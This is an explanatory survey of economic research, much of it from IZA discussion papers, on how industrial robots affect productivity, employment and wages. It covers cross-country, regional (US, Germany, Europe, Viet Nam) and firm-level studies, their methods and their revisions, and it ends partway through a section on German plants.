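# IZA discussion papers on industrial robots, employment and wages

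## The IZA series and the first cross-country study of robots

Industrial robots are programmable machines that weld, assemble, cut and carry things, mostly in factories. People have worried about machines taking jobs since the Luddites, but until the 2010s economists had almost no figures on how many robots each industry used. With these figures, they could compare industries, regions, firms and workers that gained many robots with those that gained few. Many of the resulting studies first circulated as discussion papers of the IZA Institute of Labor Economics in Bonn.

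Klaus F. Zimmermann founded IZA in April 1998 in cooperation with the Deutsche Post Foundation and the University of Bonn, according to his website. The foundation funded the institute until 2025. Its trustees explained in *Strategic Realignment of the Deutsche Post Stiftung* (2025) that the logistics company DHL Group had stopped funding the foundation, and that it would now concentrate on climate and sustainability and no longer run its own research institutes. The Bonn institute closed at the end of 2025, and the IZA@LISER Network now lists it as in liquidation. IZA (2025) announced in August that its research network and paper series would move to the Luxembourg Institute of Socio-Economic Research (LISER), a public institute, on 1 January 2026, and LISER has run them since.

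A discussion paper is a draft that researchers circulate for comments, usually before a journal has accepted it. IZA warns readers in a standard notice that the work is often preliminary and that the opinions are the authors' own. Authors also tend to issue the same draft in several series at once. *Robots at Work* (Graetz and Michaels 2015) provided the first systematic estimates of how industrial robots affect productivity and hours worked. It is number 8938 in the IZA series, and the Centre for Economic Performance in London and the Centre for Economic Policy Research also issued it that year. A journal version followed in 2018, and counting all of these as separate findings would overstate the evidence.

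### Three effects and an instrument

When a car plant installs robots to do welding that people did, it needs fewer welders for each car. Economists call this fall in demand for labour the displacement effect. The robots also make cars cheaper to produce, and if the plant cuts its prices and sells more cars, it needs more people for the work that robots still can't do. This rise in demand for labour is the productivity effect. New technology can also create tasks that nobody did before, such as programming the robots, and the extra demand for labour from these tasks is the reinstatement effect.

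Theory alone does not settle which of these is largest, and simple comparisons can mislead. A booming industry may buy robots and hire workers at the same time, so robots will seem to raise employment even if they do not. Researchers therefore look for an instrument, which is a variable that changes robot use but should affect jobs and pay only through that change. If industries with a high value of the instrument adopt more robots and then shed workers, the robots are a plausible cause. This reasoning assumes that the instrument does not affect jobs and pay in any other way, which no statistical test can fully confirm.

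### How Graetz and Michaels counted robots

Georg Graetz of Uppsala University and Guy Michaels of the London School of Economics took their robot data from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry body whose delivery counts most later studies also use. The IFR follows the standard ISO 8373, which defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator with three or more axes. A manipulator is a mechanism of jointed or sliding segments that grips or moves objects. The data exclude any machine that fails part of this definition, such as one that can do only a single job, even if it replaces many workers. They therefore cover a fairly narrow part of automation.

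Nearly all robot suppliers report their deliveries to the IFR, which sorts them by country, industry and year. To estimate how many robots each industry had in use, Graetz and Michaels started with the IFR's estimate for 1993, then each year subtracted 10% of the existing stock for wear and added the new deliveries. The IFR instead assumes that every robot works for exactly twelve years. Nobody knows the true service life very well, but Graetz and Michaels reached much the same conclusions with rates of 5% and 15%.

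They matched these stocks to EU KLEMS, a database of output, hours and capital by industry. The resulting panel covers 14 industries in 17 countries (the United States, South Korea, Australia and fourteen in Europe) from 1993 to 2007. Nine of the industries are branches of manufacturing, and the other five are agriculture, mining, construction, utilities, and education and research. Because the panel ends in 2007, it excludes the Great Recession.

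The data have several gaps, and anyone who uses the IFR counts inherits them:

- For ten of the 17 countries the IFR had no breakdown by industry in the early years. The American breakdown starts only in 2004. Graetz and Michaels filled the gap by dividing each country's total according to its later pattern of deliveries, so the American figures for 1993 are partly a projection backwards. Their main results held up in the seven countries with full records.
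- About 16% of deliveries fall outside the 14 industries, mostly because the IFR lists them as "unspecified".
- Japan is missing because changes in what counted as a robot had broken its series, and China because EU KLEMS did not cover it.
- A robot from 2007 counts the same as one from 1993, although robots improved a great deal. List prices in six large economies roughly halved between 1990 and 2005, and after adjustment for quality they fell by almost 80%.

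Average robot density rose from 0.58 to 1.48 robots per million hours worked. A million hours is roughly a year's work for 600 full-time employees, so even the later figure is small. Density varied enormously between industries, rising from 5.4 to 13.4 in transport equipment manufacturing and from 0.01 to 0.03 in construction. Half of the 238 country-industry pairs gained hardly any robots, while one gained 28 per million hours. A few car industries can determine the result when the data are this skewed, so Graetz and Michaels ranked all 238 changes and used each pair's percentile instead of the raw change. That choice later became one of the main points of dispute.

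### When robots draw workers in

To work out what they should expect, Graetz and Michaels wrote down a model with two sectors. One produces with robots and workers, the other with workers only. Two numbers govern what happens when robots get cheaper. The first, σ (sigma), measures how readily firms switch between workers and robots. The second, ε (epsilon), measures how readily consumers switch between the two sectors' products. Cheaper robots always raise output per hour in the robot-using sector. What happens to its workforce follows from one equation:

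L_R / L_N = (Y_R / L_R)^(ε/σ − 1)

Here L_R and L_N are the hours worked in the sectors with and without robots, and Y_R is the output of the sector with robots. If ε is larger than σ, the exponent is positive and hours in the sector with robots rise, because consumers respond to its lower prices more strongly than firms replace people with robots. Hours there fall if σ is larger.

Suppose an economy has no robots and 1,000 workers, with 500 in each sector. Robots then raise output per hour in the first sector by 20%. With ε = 3 and σ = 2, the ratio of hours becomes 1.2 to the power of one half, or about 1.10, and the first sector grows to 523 workers. With ε = 2 and σ = 3, the ratio is about 0.94 and the first sector shrinks to 485 workers.

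The value of ε depends on what is being compared. Few people will buy a car instead of a house because cars got cheaper, so ε may be low between industries in one country. It may be very high between German and American cars, in which case an industry that adopts robots can gain jobs while its foreign rivals lose them. Graetz and Michaels fixed the total amount of labour in their model, so workers can move between sectors but cannot become unemployed. The model also has no new tasks, so it leaves out the reinstatement effect.

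### The replaceability instrument

Graetz and Michaels distrusted a plain comparison of industries because robot makers may aim their products at the industries they expect to grow. Errors in the robot counts would also make any real effect harder to detect. To address both problems, they used an instrumental variable they called replaceability.

They started from the IFR's list of robot applications, such as welding, processing and assembling, and searched for those words in the occupation titles of the 2000 US census. An occupation counted as replaceable if its title contained one of them. They then used the 1980 census, from before robots were common, to calculate the share of each industry's hours that came from replaceable occupations. The idea is that an industry with many welders in 1980 had more use for robots once they became cheap, whatever its other prospects. The measure strongly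 predicted robot adoption.

They also checked industries that still had no robots in 1993 and found that the more replaceable ones had not grown any differently between 1979 and 1993. This makes it less likely that replaceability merely picks out industries that were already following a different trend, though the check covers only 72 of the 238 pairs and its estimates are imprecise.

The weak point is that replaceability comes from American data and has one value per industry, the same for every country. Graetz and Michaels could therefore allow for a separate trend in each country but not in each industry. If carmaking and farming followed different trends after 1993 for reasons unrelated to robots, the instrument could not separate that difference from the effect of robots. They tried two alternatives, one of them a shift-share design like those in the regional studies, and found similar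 effects on productivity. However, both alternatives had little power once the regression included industry trends.

### What they found

Robot use was associated with higher productivity. In the ordinary regression with country trends, moving from the bottom of the robot ranking to the top added 0.57 to the logarithm of output per hour over the 14 years, or about 4.1 percentage points of extra growth a year. The estimate using the instrument was 0.87.

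To estimate the effect on whole economies, Graetz and Michaels calculated what would have happened if robot density had stayed at its 1993 level. They used a deliberately low coefficient, 0.35, from an ordinary regression that allowed for both country and industry trends. Without the increase in robots, productivity in the 14 industries would have been about 16% lower in 2007. Since these industries made up roughly a third of the economy, overall productivity would have been about 5% lower. By this calculation, robots added 0.37 percentage points to annual GDP growth and 0.36 to annual productivity growth over the period. Graetz and Michaels compared this with steam power, which added about 0.35 points a year to British productivity growth, but for sixty years. The robot industry later used the estimate in public debate. The estimate comes from the ordinary regression rather than the instrument,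 so it lacks the instrument's protection against reverse causation.

The gains also seemed to shrink as robots accumulated. The quarter of country-industry pairs with the fastest adoption gained more than ten times as many robots per hour worked as the next quarter, but their productivity advantage was only about twice as large.

Average wages also rose, but by much less than productivity. The instrumental-variable coefficient was 0.07, about a twelfth of the one for productivity. For total hours, the ordinary regression coefficient was close to zero (0.03), while the instrumental-variable estimate was −0.27 but not statistically significant at the 5% level. The data are consistent with no effect on hours, but also with a fairly large loss.

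The losses in hours fell on workers with less education. In the instrumental-variable estimates, robots reduced the hours of low-skilled workers (−0.43) and, to a lesser extent, middle-skilled workers (−0.26), and left those of college graduates roughly unchanged. The ordinary regressions also show reductions for the two lower groups, but only weakly, which is why Graetz and Michaels wrote only of "some evidence".

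Graetz and Michaels (2018) published the journal version, *Robots at work*, in the *Review of Economics and Statistics*. They added a finding that robots lowered output prices, and a second instrument, the share of an industry's tasks that involve reaching and handling. They now summarised the effect on skills as a smaller share of employment for low-skilled workers, and still found no significant fall in total employment. The productivity estimate barely changed, at 0.37 points a year in the accepted manuscript and 0.36 in the published abstract.

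### The objection from Vienna

Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (2021) reran the analysis with code that Graetz and Michaels had given them. Their paper, *Robots at Work?*, published by the Austrian research institute WIFO rather than IZA, objected to the choice of industries. Manufacturing and mining gained 1.8 robots per million hours on average, compared with 0.03 in agriculture, construction, utilities, and education and research. When all these industries are in one sample, much of the estimate comes from comparing factories with farms and schools, which differ in many ways besides robots. The replaceability instrument also cannot account for industry trends.

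The percentile ranking makes this worse because the regression treats the step from the 5th percentile to the median as equal to the step from the median to the 95th. In an earlier version of the paper, Bekhtiar and colleagues pointed out that the first step represents 0.09 extra robots per million hours and the second represents 7.8.

They then kept only the nine manufacturing branches and mining, and added controls for trade and for the age and sex of the workforce. The table gives their estimates with the replaceability instrument. Each number is the effect of moving from the bottom of the robot ranking to the top, and an asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

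| Outcome | All 14 industries | Manufacturing and mining |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour (log) | 1.207* | 0.614* |
| Output prices (log) | −0.879* | −0.496 |
| Hours worked (log) | −0.682* | 0.617 |
| Average wage (log) | 0.049 | −0.054* |
| High-skilled share of hours (points) | 4.3* | 0.9* |
| Middle-skilled share of hours (points) | 9.4 | −0.4 |
| Low-skilled share of hours (points) | −13.7* | −0.5 |

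The productivity effect remains, but at about half its original size. Bekhtiar and colleagues estimate that robots added about 0.25 percentage points a year to growth. For this estimate they followed the original method and got a coefficient of 0.37, compared with 0.35 in the original, so the lower total seems to come mostly from applying the coefficient to fewer industries.

The results for workers change more. With the original controls and all 14 industries, the wage effect was positive and significant (0.084). Among the industries that really use robots, it is negative, but significant only with controls for age and sex. The large loss for low-skilled workers disappears. Some of the ordinary regressions suggest that middle-skilled workers lost ground instead, a pattern known as job polarisation, but the instrumental-variable estimates do not confirm this, and Bekhtiar and colleagues call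 the evidence inconclusive.

The sign for hours changes because hours fell by about 16% in manufacturing and mining between 1993 and 2007 but rose by about 2% in the other industries. A comparison across all 14 industries therefore picks up the general decline of factory work, whatever caused it. Within manufacturing and mining, the estimate is positive, meaning that hours fell less where robots spread faster, but it is not statistically significant.

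Graetz and Michaels had come close to this result themselves. When they left out construction, utilities, and education and research as a check in the 2015 paper, the instrumental-variable estimate for productivity dropped from 0.87 to 0.15, and the one for hours rose from −0.27 to 0.62. They put more weight on the ordinary regressions with industry trends, where leaving those industries out made little difference.

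The second instrument, based on reaching and handling tasks in 1980, performs worse than the first. More of these tasks predicts more robots later across all industries but fewer within manufacturing, which is implausible because robots typically perform such tasks. An instrument has to affect adoption in the same direction everywhere, and Bekhtiar and colleagues advise caution in using this one.

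Bekhtiar and colleagues' estimates also have limits. The smaller sample has ten industries, so the replaceability instrument takes only ten values, and adding the workforce controls meant dropping four countries. Their conclusions also softened as they revised the paper. In February 2021 they wrote that the original effects "collapse" when the sample includes only highly robotised industries; in December they reported that the productivity effect halved. For 2010 to 2015 they found a productivity effect of similar size, but the estimate was too imprecise to rely on. The *Journal of Applied Econometrics* published their paper in 2024.

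Schneider, who works at Goethe University Frankfurt and at the machinery makers' association VDMA, found in a meta-analysis of studies on robots and productivity that the statistical method, the control variables and the robot data can all influence the size of the estimated effect.

The two sides disagree about the size of the effect on productivity. Neither sample can be used to measure the effect on jobs across a whole economy. If a factory worker loses a job to a robot and finds one in a shop, these data show only the hours lost in the factory's industry, because retail is not among the 14 industries covered. Bekhtiar and colleagues concluded that the employment question needs data on firms, local labour markets or individual workers.

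## Robots and local labour markets: lost factory jobs and new service jobs

A lost factory job and the shop job that replaces it are often in the same area, so comparing areas can capture both. Two studies, one on the United States and one on Germany, became the model for this work, though both first appeared outside the IZA series. Both found that robots reduced factory employment, but they differ on what happened to other jobs nearby. Later IZA papers try to explain why robots seem to affect some countries more than others.

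### Measuring a region's exposure

The IFR has no robot counts for towns or regions. Economists fill the gap with a shift-share design, which spreads each industry's new robots across the country according to where its workers were at the start:

E_r = Σ_i (L_ri / L_r) × A_i

Here E_r is the robot exposure of region r, L_ri / L_r is industry i's initial share of the region's jobs, and A_i is the number of new robots per thousand workers in that industry nationwide.

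Suppose carmakers install 50 new robots per thousand workers and every other industry installs 1. In a town where carmakers provide 20% of jobs, exposure is 0.20 × 50 + 0.80 × 1 = 10.8 robots per thousand workers. In a town where they provide 2%, exposure is 0.02 × 50 + 0.98 × 1 = 1.98. Economists then check whether jobs and pay grew more slowly in the first town than in the second.

These robot counts are predictions, since nobody knows how many robots each town has. The formula assumes that an industry automates at the same pace throughout the country, and it gives a few places very high values. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) puts the average rise in German regions between 1994 and 2014 at 4.6 robots per thousand workers. Half of the regions lie between 1.4 and 4.5, and the highest values are in the car towns of Wolfsburg, Dingolfing-Landau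 and Ingolstadt.

### Why robots in other countries serve as the instrument

A region's exposure may still reflect things other than robot technology. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) note that American carmakers might buy robots because unions have pushed up wages, or that a recession in Detroit might change both hiring and robot purchases. They therefore used robot growth in the same industries in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden as their instrument. A wage dispute in Michigan is unlikely to explain why Italian factories buy robots. The five countries were also ahead of the United States in robotics, so their purchases indicate what the technology had made possible. Acemoglu and Restrepo left out Germany because it was so far ahead. The instrument also uses each area's mix of industries in 1970, before robots could have affected it.

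The estimate is causal only if the industries that adopted robots fastest in Europe did not also suffer some other shock that cut American jobs. If Chinese competition, for example, hit the same industries on both continents and pushed them to automate, the estimate would wrongly include jobs lost to imports. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that areas with high exposure to robots had followed much the same path as others between 1970 and 1990. Their results also held when they controlled for Chinese imports, offshoring, routine work and investment in computers, and when they dropped Detroit. Both findings make a hidden shock less likely.

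Even with a sound instrument, comparing regions leaves out gains that the whole country shares. Suppose robots eliminate 3% of jobs in one town and none in another, and cheaper cars then raise employment by 1% in both. Employment ends up 2% lower in the first town and 1% higher in the second. Comparing the towns gives a loss of three percentage points, but if they are the same size, total employment has fallen by only 0.5%. To estimate the national effect from regional differences, economists need a model of how regions trade with each other, and the result depends partly on that model.

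### The United States: losses spread to local services

Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 722 commuting zones (groups of counties that approximate local labour markets) between 1990 and 2007. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of a zone's population in work by 0.39 percentage points, or about six jobs per robot, and hourly wages by 0.77%, relative to other zones.

Six jobs is more than a robot plausibly replaces on the factory floor. In their model, Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that a robot does the work of three people in the tasks it takes over. The estimate also includes jobs lost because people who have lost work or pay spend less locally. Employment fell in construction, retail and personal services as well as in manufacturing, and in the model these local services account for about two-thirds of the fall in labour demand.

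The national losses are smaller than the local ones because other areas benefit from cheaper goods and from the profits on robots. When the model includes trade between zones, one more robot per thousand workers lowers the national employment ratio by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. That is a loss of 3.3 jobs per robot, or about 400,000 jobs in total. Acemoglu and Restrepo advise more caution with the national figures than with the local ones, because the national figures depend on extra assumptions, such as a 30% cost saving from robots.

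The early version of *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2017), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, estimated losses of 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points in the employment ratio and 0.25% to 0.5% in wages. The 2020 national estimates fall within these ranges and the local ones are above them, so a citation of the study is clear only if it states both the version and the kind of estimate.

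The size of the effect also depends on the period. When Acemoglu and Restrepo extended the data to 2014, the local employment loss shrank to 0.25 points while the wage loss grew to 1.13%. They suggest that employment may have partly recovered as wages fell. Because the early American robot data have no industry breakdown, Acemoglu and Restrepo scaled up the change between 2004 and 2007 to cover the whole period, which adds some uncertainty to the main estimates.

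### Germany: factory jobs fell and service jobs grew

Germany had 7.6 robots per thousand workers in 2014, compared with 1.6 in the United States, and a much larger share of its workforce was in manufacturing. If robots had the same effect everywhere, they should have done more damage in Germany. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2017) tested this in *German Robots*, published by the research institute of the Federal Employment Agency. They used social security records from 402 German districts, with robot growth in seven other European countries as their instrument.

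They found no effect on total employment between 1994 and 2014, but a clear loss of manufacturing jobs. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the ratio of manufacturing jobs to population by 0.0595 percentage points. The records covered about 28 jobs for every 100 residents, so a thousand workers correspond to roughly 3,556 residents, and each robot meant a loss of 2.1 manufacturing jobs (0.0595% of 3,556). German industry added 130,428 robots over the period, which implies a loss of about 275,000 manufacturing jobs, or 23% of the sector's total decline. Job gains outside manufacturing offset this loss.

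In the 2021 version, Dauth and colleagues lowered the estimate to 1.7 manufacturing jobs lost per robot, with 2.0 jobs gained in the rest of the local economy. They did not repeat the national total. The same multiplication with 1.7 gives about 220,000 manufacturing jobs lost.

Most of the new jobs were in business services, such as IT, cleaning and security, which firms buy from other firms. Employment in shops, hotels and restaurants hardly grew. In the United States, local services shrank because households had less to spend, whereas in Germany firms seem to have bought more from local suppliers. Some of this may be outsourcing, with cleaners who used to count as factory employees now counted as service workers.

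The offset is less certain than the headline suggests, for three reasons:

- **Precision.** Regions with similar industries tend to have similar fortunes, so ordinary standard errors can make shift-share results look too precise. With the corrected errors in the 2021 version, the estimates for manufacturing losses and service gains are each only about 1.6 times their standard error, which falls short of the usual 5% significance level.
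- **The car industry.** Robots in car plants and robots in other industries reduced manufacturing employment by similar amounts. Only the car robots went with a sizeable gain in services.
- **Timing.** When Dauth and colleagues split the period in 2017, they found significant overall job losses in the second decade, from 2004 to 2014. A separate data set for those years shows no significant change in the employment ratio.

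Manufacturing employment grew slightly faster in the more exposed western regions between 1984 and 1994, so the later losses do not look like the continuation of an earlier decline.

### Who lost the factory jobs

The German records track people from job to job, so Dauth and colleagues could split the change in employment by where people working in 2014 had been in 1994. The table shows the effect of one more robot per thousand workers, as a percentage of each sector's 1994 employment.

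| Where the workers of 2014 were in 1994 | Manufacturing | Other sectors |
|---|---|---|
| In the same plant | +0.17 | −0.05 |
| In another plant in the same sector | −0.25 | −0.04 |
| Not yet in the labour market | −0.25 | +0.57 |
| In the region's other sector | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| In another region | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Out of work | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Total | −0.47 | +0.72 |

Incumbent workers became more likely to stay in their original plant but less likely to move to another factory, which on balance left slightly fewer of them in manufacturing. More than half of the total loss came from people who had not yet started work in 1994. Factories hired fewer of them, and more began their careers in services. Young people in exposed regions also became more likely to get a university degree and less likely to complete an apprenticeship.

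Workers in exposed industries stayed longer with their employer: over twenty years, someone at the 75th percentile of exposure spent 171 more days in the original plant than someone at the 25th. About three-quarters of the extra employment in the original plant came from people who had changed occupation there. Their new occupations typically involved less routine work and paid better.

Dauth and colleagues suggest that dismissal costs and strong worker representation partly explain this. In regions with above-average union membership, the effect on staying in the same plant was twice as large as elsewhere, and the loss of manufacturing jobs was about a third as large. But the estimates for both groups of regions are imprecise, and unionised regions may differ in other ways.

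### How the German wage result changed

In 2017, Dauth and colleagues concluded that incumbent workers had received lower wages in exchange for job security. Over twenty years, a worker at the 75th percentile of exposure to robots earned €1,266 less in total than one at the 25th, or only about €63 a year. The gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles was almost €800 a year. Workers with an apprenticeship lost earnings, while university graduates gained. Dauth and colleagues thought that unions and works councils, which represent employees inside German firms, might have accepted lower pay to protect jobs.

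The 2021 version no longer supports that account. Dauth and colleagues found hardly any effect on average earnings. People who stayed in their plant earned more there, but lower earnings from other employers cancelled out the gain. They dropped the earlier conclusion that robots favour educated workers as such. Occupation mattered more than education, and machine operators had the clearest losses. Over twenty years, a machine operator at the 75th percentile of exposure lost in total about 41% of initial annual pay compared with one at the 25th.

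The coefficient for earnings went from −0.80 in 2017 to −0.42 in 2021, but much of the change is in precision, as the standard error rose from 0.29 to 1.11. The 2017 calculation clustered workers by combination of industry and federal state. The 2021 calculation clustered them only by the 20 industries across which the robot data vary, which is more cautious because workers in one industry face the same robot growth wherever they live. Dauth and colleagues also revised how they matched robots to industries and changed the sample of workers. The 2021 estimate is compatible with both no loss and a loss as large as the one reported in 2017.

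### Is Germany typical of Europe?

In *The Impact of Robots on Labour Market Transitions in Europe* (IZA Discussion Paper No. 15303), Bachmann, Gonschor and colleagues (2022) studied how often people move between work and unemployment. The paper covers 1998 to 2017 and 16 countries: Austria, Belgium, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Italy, Poland, Portugal, Slovakia, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The EU Labour Force Survey asks people whether they have a job now and had one a year earlier. Bachmann and colleagues linked the answers to robot exposure in each person's occupation, and used robot growth in comparable countries as the instrument.

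On average, exposure to robots made workers a little less likely to lose their jobs and unemployed people a little more likely to find one. Bachmann and colleagues also calculated what employment would have been without the increase in robots. They estimate that the increase raised employment between 2004 and 2017 by about 1–2% of the working-age population, mainly because fewer people lost their jobs. The study leaves out anyone who moved into or out of the labour force, so it would miss an older worker who gave up looking for a job after a plant automated.

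Labour costs at the start of the period explain part of the difference between countries. Firms gain more from replacing expensive workers, and robots benefited workers more where labour costs were low or average than where they were high. Poland, Slovakia and Hungary had some of the lowest costs, while the Nordic countries, the German-speaking countries and Belgium had the highest. Robots helped young people find work in most countries, but slightly reduced their chances in the countries with the highest labour costs. This is consistent with the fall in factory hiring in Germany.

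The evidence on labour market institutions is weaker. Where unions covered more workers, changes in job loss accounted for more of the employment effect, as the German results might suggest. The same was true where employment protection was less strict, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that dismissal costs kept people in their jobs.

Kapetaniou and Pissarides (2022) offer a different explanation in *Productive Robots and Industrial Employment* (IZA paper 15056). They studied hours worked by industry in the United States and twelve European countries from 2006 to 2016. Without a measure of innovation, they could not estimate the effect of robots precisely. They then added an index of each country's capacity to innovate. The index averages six scores from the World Economic Forum's surveys of executives, on topics such as the supply of engineers and company spending on research.

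With the index included, robots replaced workers much more in countries that scored poorly. In electronics, robots sharply reduced hours worked in countries such as Italy and Spain but increased them in countries such as Germany and the United States. In transport equipment, the largest user of robots, they reduced hours in low-scoring countries and had no clear effect in high-scoring ones. Outside manufacturing, robots replaced workers regardless of the country's score.

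Kapetaniou and Pissarides propose two mechanisms. Innovative countries have more productive factories, so they can win more foreign customers when robots lower their costs. They also have more scientists and engineers, which makes it profitable for firms to create jobs in research, design and management alongside the robots. The result held with two other innovation indices and with three sets of instruments for robot density. With only thirteen countries, though, it is hard to separate the effect of innovation from the effects of other differences between countries such as Germany and Italy.

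The two explanations also rank countries differently. Germany should do well under one because it innovates, and badly under the other because its labour is expensive. Innovation also doesn't explain the contrast between the American and German regional studies, since both countries have strong innovation systems. Unlike the regional studies, however, Kapetaniou and Pissarides's study estimates hours within an industry, so it leaves out the local services that account for much of the contrast.

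The small overall effect found in Germany may not hold for regions elsewhere in Europe. Kapetaniou and Pissarides cite a 2018 study by Chiacchio, Petropoulos and Pichler that found large negative effects on employment in local labour markets in the European Union. This is closer to the American result and conflicts with the gains that Bachmann and colleagues estimate from movements in and out of work.

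### Viet Nam: more jobs, but not for everyone

Evidence from poorer countries is also mixed. Bachmann and colleagues cite de Vries and colleagues (2020), who linked robots to a falling share of routine manual jobs in rich countries but not in emerging ones. Kapetaniou and Pissarides cite Carbonero, Ernst and Weber (2018), who found that robots reduced hours more in emerging economies than in developed ones.

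In *Industrial Automation and Jobs in an Emerging Economy* (IZA paper 18845), Arias, César and colleagues (2026) applied the regional method to Viet Nam. They compared districts by their exposure to robots, based on each district's initial industries and the worldwide spread of robots in those industries. Between 2014 and 2020, robot adoption raised employment and wages and drew skilled workers into the more exposed districts. Output, productivity and trade also grew faster there.

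Workers with middle or high skills received most of the gains. Low-skilled workers left the district or moved into informal employment, which usually lacks a contract or social insurance. This complicates the wage result, because the departure of the lowest-paid workers can by itself raise a district's average pay.

Neighbouring districts gained too, which Arias and colleagues attribute to supply links between firms and higher demand for local goods and services. Comparing an exposed district with a neighbour that shares its gains will understate the total benefit. Migration has a less certain effect on the comparison, since a low-skilled worker who leaves an exposed district may find a job elsewhere or be unemployed there.

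## Robots inside firms: which workers gain and which lose

Regional comparisons do not show which firms bought robots or which of their employees gained or lost, so economists have matched firms' robot records to tax and social security data on their workers. Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2023), in *Robots and Workers* (IZA paper 15997), list studies from France, Spain, Canada and Denmark in which firms took on more staff after adopting robots. Robots could still reduce factory employment overall, because firms with robots take sales from firms without them. Firms that adopt robots also tend to be larger and more productive beforehand, so part of their faster growth may have other causes.

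### Why a firm can grow while its industry loses jobs

Deng, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Robots, Occupations, and Worker Age* (IZA paper 16128), use a simple model of a firm's decision to adopt. Installing robots has a fixed cost, while the savings grow with output, so only firms that are already productive and large find it worthwhile. Employment at an adopting firm then changes by this ratio:

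L_after / L_before = (1 − θ) × c^(σ − η)

Here θ is the share of the firm's tasks that robots take over, and c is the cost of producing one unit with robots as a fraction of the old cost. The parameter σ measures how easily the firm can substitute one task for another, and η measures how strongly its customers respond to its price.

Suppose robots take over 20% of tasks and cut the unit cost by 10%, and σ is 0.5. If η is 3, the ratio is 0.8 × 0.9^(−2.5), or about 1.04, so the firm's employment grows by about 4%. If η is 2, the ratio is about 0.94, so employment falls by about 6%.

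Customers can switch to a firm from its rivals, so η is usually higher for one firm than for a whole industry. Robots can therefore add jobs at the firm that buys them and still reduce jobs in the industry. For example, if an adopter with 200 workers grows by 4% and rivals with a total of 800 workers shrink by 2%, the adopter gains 8 jobs and the rivals lose 16, so the industry loses 8. In a study that only compared the adopter with its rivals, robots would appear to raise employment by six percentage points.

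Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen measured which workers gained and which lost from robots in the Netherlands. They combined trade records of robot imports with company accounts and tax registers for 2009 to 2020, covering manufacturing, construction, energy, mining and transport. Only 218 of the 46,914 firms adopted robots. These firms had 528 workers on average, compared with 86 at the others, and produced more than ten times as much value added. Among several firm characteristics from 2009, only size predicted which firms would adopt robots later.

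To allow for these differences, they tracked each firm over time and let firms of different initial size and productivity follow different trends. Relative to comparable firms, firms that adopted robots raised output by 14.9% and hours worked by 4.3%. Their labour share, the part of value added that goes to wages, fell by 4.6 percentage points.

To estimate the effect on rival firms, Acemoglu and colleagues calculated the share of each industry's sales that came from firms with robots. A rise of one standard deviation in this share, or about ten percentage points, reduced hours at firms without robots by about 6%. They used robot growth in South Korea and Taiwan five years earlier as an instrument, because both countries were ahead in robotics and hardly compete with Dutch firms.

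Together, the adopters' gains and their rivals' losses imply that hours in the industry fell by about 2.7%. This total is rough because only the estimate for rivals uses an instrumental variable. If adopters would have grown even without robots, their gain from robots is smaller than estimated and the net loss is larger.

Shrinking rivals also complicate the estimate for adopters because the comparison group includes them. Acemoglu and colleagues got very similar results when they left out non-adopters in the same industry. Domestic losses may be smaller where rivals are mostly foreign. Deng and colleagues cite a finding by Aghion and co-authors that firms take less business from each other in sectors with international competition.

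### Dutch workers: a wider pay gap

Acemoglu and colleagues then followed about 333,000 people who had worked in these industries at some point between 2009 and 2020. They expected the displacement effect to hit people whose tasks robots can do and the productivity effect to help their colleagues. They defined the directly affected workers in three ways:

- Blue-collar routine workers have manual jobs that score high on an index of routine tasks. They make up about a tenth of the workforce.
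- Replaceable workers have occupations that count as replaceable in Graetz and Michaels's index. They are also about a tenth.
- Low-education workers have at most ten years of schooling. They make up about a third of the workforce, but only 19% at firms that adopt robots.

The table gives the effect of robot adoption on hourly wages, in approximate percent. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

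| | Blue-collar routine | Replaceable | Low education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly affected workers | −5.4* | −6.1* | −6.9* |
| Other workers | +3.4* | +3.2* | +4.9* |
| Directly affected, following the same people | −0.8 | −1.4 | −1.3 |
| Others, following the same people | +1.5* | +1.4* | +1.8* |
| Gap between the groups within a firm | −2.3* | −2.6* | −3.4* |

The large effects in the top two rows partly reflect differences in whom firms employ. When the regression follows the same people, the gains for other workers shrink by more than half. The losses for directly affected workers are no longer significant under any of the three definitions, though the pay gap within firms still is under all of them. The evidence that robots widen pay differences within a firm is therefore stronger than the evidence that they cut anyone's hourly wage.

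Effects on employment are small. In the revised version of the paper, directly affected workers became about 0.8 percentage points less likely to be employed and their colleagues about 0.4 points more likely, though most of these estimates are not significant. Acemoglu and colleagues think strict Dutch rules on dismissal may explain the small effects. Directly affected workers also worked about 3% fewer hours, and their colleagues roughly 1% fewer. Total hours at adopting firms still rose because of new hires, whom the analysis of individual workers largely leaves out.

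The revision appeared in December 2025 as the accepted manuscript for the *Journal of Labor Economics*. The wage estimates did not change, but the explanation for them did. In 2023, Acemoglu and colleagues wrote that more productive workers tend to work for the productive firms that adopt robots. In the revision, *Robots and Workers*, Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025) tested whether this sorting happens before or after the robots arrive. They found that, in jobs that robots do not do, firms that later adopted robots already employed people with about 7% higher earning potential. There was little sign that robots then changed who worked there.

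They also changed how they measure employment, counting unemployed people only in their first year out of work. The employment gap between the two groups narrowed from about 1.5 percentage points to 1.2. In a new check by age and sex, the effects were worse for women and for workers aged 55 and over.

Robots also affected pay at firms that did not use them. When competitors' adoption rose by one standard deviation, wages at these firms rose by about 3% for workers other than blue-collar routine workers. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that adopters bid up pay by competing for these workers. Firms without robots then face higher wage costs while losing customers. The estimates for their blue-collar routine workers are too imprecise to show whether pay fell, but it clearly fell relative to their colleagues' pay.

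### German plants: more young workers and more turnover

Deng and colleagues studied German factories that installed robots for the first time. They added questions on robots to the 2019 wave of the IAB Establishment Panel, a survey of nearly 16,000 workplaces, and linked the answers to social security records. The resulting sample had 116 manufacturing plants that adopted robots between 2015 and 2018 and 1,962 that had none. Their event study compares the two groups year by year, from three years before adoption to one year after.

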